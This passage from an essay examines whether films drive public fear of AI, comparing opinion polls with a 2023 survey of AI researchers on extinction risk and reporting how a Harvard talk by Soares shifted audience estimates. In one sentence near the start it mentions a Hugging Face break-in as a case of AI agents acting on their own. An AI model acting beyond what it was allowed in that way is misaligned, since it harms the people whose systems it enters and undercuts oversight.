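The content of a fear also doesn't reliably show where it came from. By September 2026, a person who worried about AI agents acting on their own could point to the Hugging Face break-in. Conversely, fears of human misuse can draw on fiction. When Slingshot asked about the military's use of AI and the surveillance of Americans, a 79-year-old woman in Kansas answered that it was "like 1984 in reality". She was using George Orwell's novel to describe something she had learned about from the news.

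Theusch expressed both kinds of fear to the Associated Press. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that his main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks, which he could picture running up and down Interstate 35 around the clock. He also brought up *The Terminator*, "where the robots came back and killed everybody", and added that people relate to that. He seems to have used the film to describe a general unease and the trucks to explain what he expected.

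The best example of reasoning from fiction in these polls comes from a 62-year-old woman in Florida, who told Slingshot that in Hollywood's films about AI and war "it never ends well. So, I am totally against AI being used in war." An American in the 2019 survey similarly asked whether nobody watched movies, because it "ALWAYS ends badly". Yudkowsky warned against this inference. Both companies chose which answers to print, so we can't tell how many other people argue this way.

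### Whether the public is far above the experts

If films inflate the public's fears, people who work on AI and know the real systems should be much less afraid. The usual comparison is a 2023 survey in which, Kestin and Soares report, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median answer was 5%, but some very high estimates raised the average to 16.2%.

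Taken literally, the public's answers put its average estimate well above the researchers'. If the 17% who told Politico's pollsters that AI was "almost certain" to destroy humanity meant a probability of 90%, they would bring the public's average to about 15% even if everyone else thought there was no risk. Any plausible figure for the people who answered "significant" or "moderate" would raise that average far above the researchers'.

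People probably did not mean their answers so literally. Politico gave respondents words to choose from, while the researchers gave numbers, and The Argument's poll suggests that many who call extinction likely do not act as if they expect it. The researchers' estimates may also be an imperfect standard. Kestin and Soares note that they might be too high or too low, since people who understand the technical difficulties may see more danger, while people who think AI very dangerous may choose another career. The survey of researchers is also three years old. Since then, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have called for a slowdown, and Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade is double the median researcher's figure for a longer period.

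Most of the concern in the polls could exist even if the public rated the danger no higher than experts do. If half of researchers think there is at least a 5% chance of a catastrophe for humanity, a person who knows only that has good reason to be "somewhat concerned" about human survival, or to want developers to go more slowly. The excess concern is limited to people who think extinction is likely or almost certain, and part of it may come from how people use words.

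Fiction could account for some of the rest, but so could trust in the most pessimistic experts. For example, a reader who believes the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* rates the danger far higher than the median researcher does, even without the influence of films.

### An hour of argument at Harvard

Soares and Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, measured how such an argument affects an audience. On March 11, 2026, Soares spoke at the university for about 13 minutes on why advanced AI might kill everyone. Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that language models might be easier to align with human goals because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. Before and after the event, people used their phones to choose one of seven ranges for the probability of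 human extinction or a similar loss of power, assuming AI companies continue largely unimpeded.

Of about 180 people in the audience, 89 answered both times. Their average estimate rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most of them, 61%, gave the same answer both times, while 33% raised their estimate and 7% lowered it. The median rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, a larger shift than the average, because a few people near the middle crossed from one broad range into the next.

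People who had heard less about the arguments raised their estimates more on average. Among the 15 who had heard only a little, nine raised their estimates, nobody lowered theirs, and the average rose by 12 points. This group also became much more confident in their answers. Among the 32 who had heard a great deal, the average rose by 3 points. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them, though two people are too few to draw conclusions from.

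The average shift among the newcomers was slightly larger than the hypothetical 10-point gap between heavy viewers and everyone else. So an hour of argument can plausibly shift people's views, at least for that evening, as much as critics suppose a lifetime of films does. Kestin and Soares did not question people again later, and they had no comparison audience that heard a different talk. One of the two researchers was also the speaker, and people who have just listened to a speaker may feel some pressure to agree with him, even in an anonymous poll.

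The results also give critics of science fiction some support. Before the talk, people who knew little about the arguments gave roughly the same high estimates as people who knew a lot. The first group may have got their estimates from films. Another possibility is that people who expect the worst are more likely to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Even the newcomers had some earlier exposure to the subject, since only one of the 89 had heard nothing about it before.

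The survey doesn't show whether the audience's beliefs became more accurate. If the median researcher of 2023 was right, the newcomers' estimates were already far too high, and a well-argued case raised them further. But if Soares is right, the increase brought them closer to what the evidence supports.
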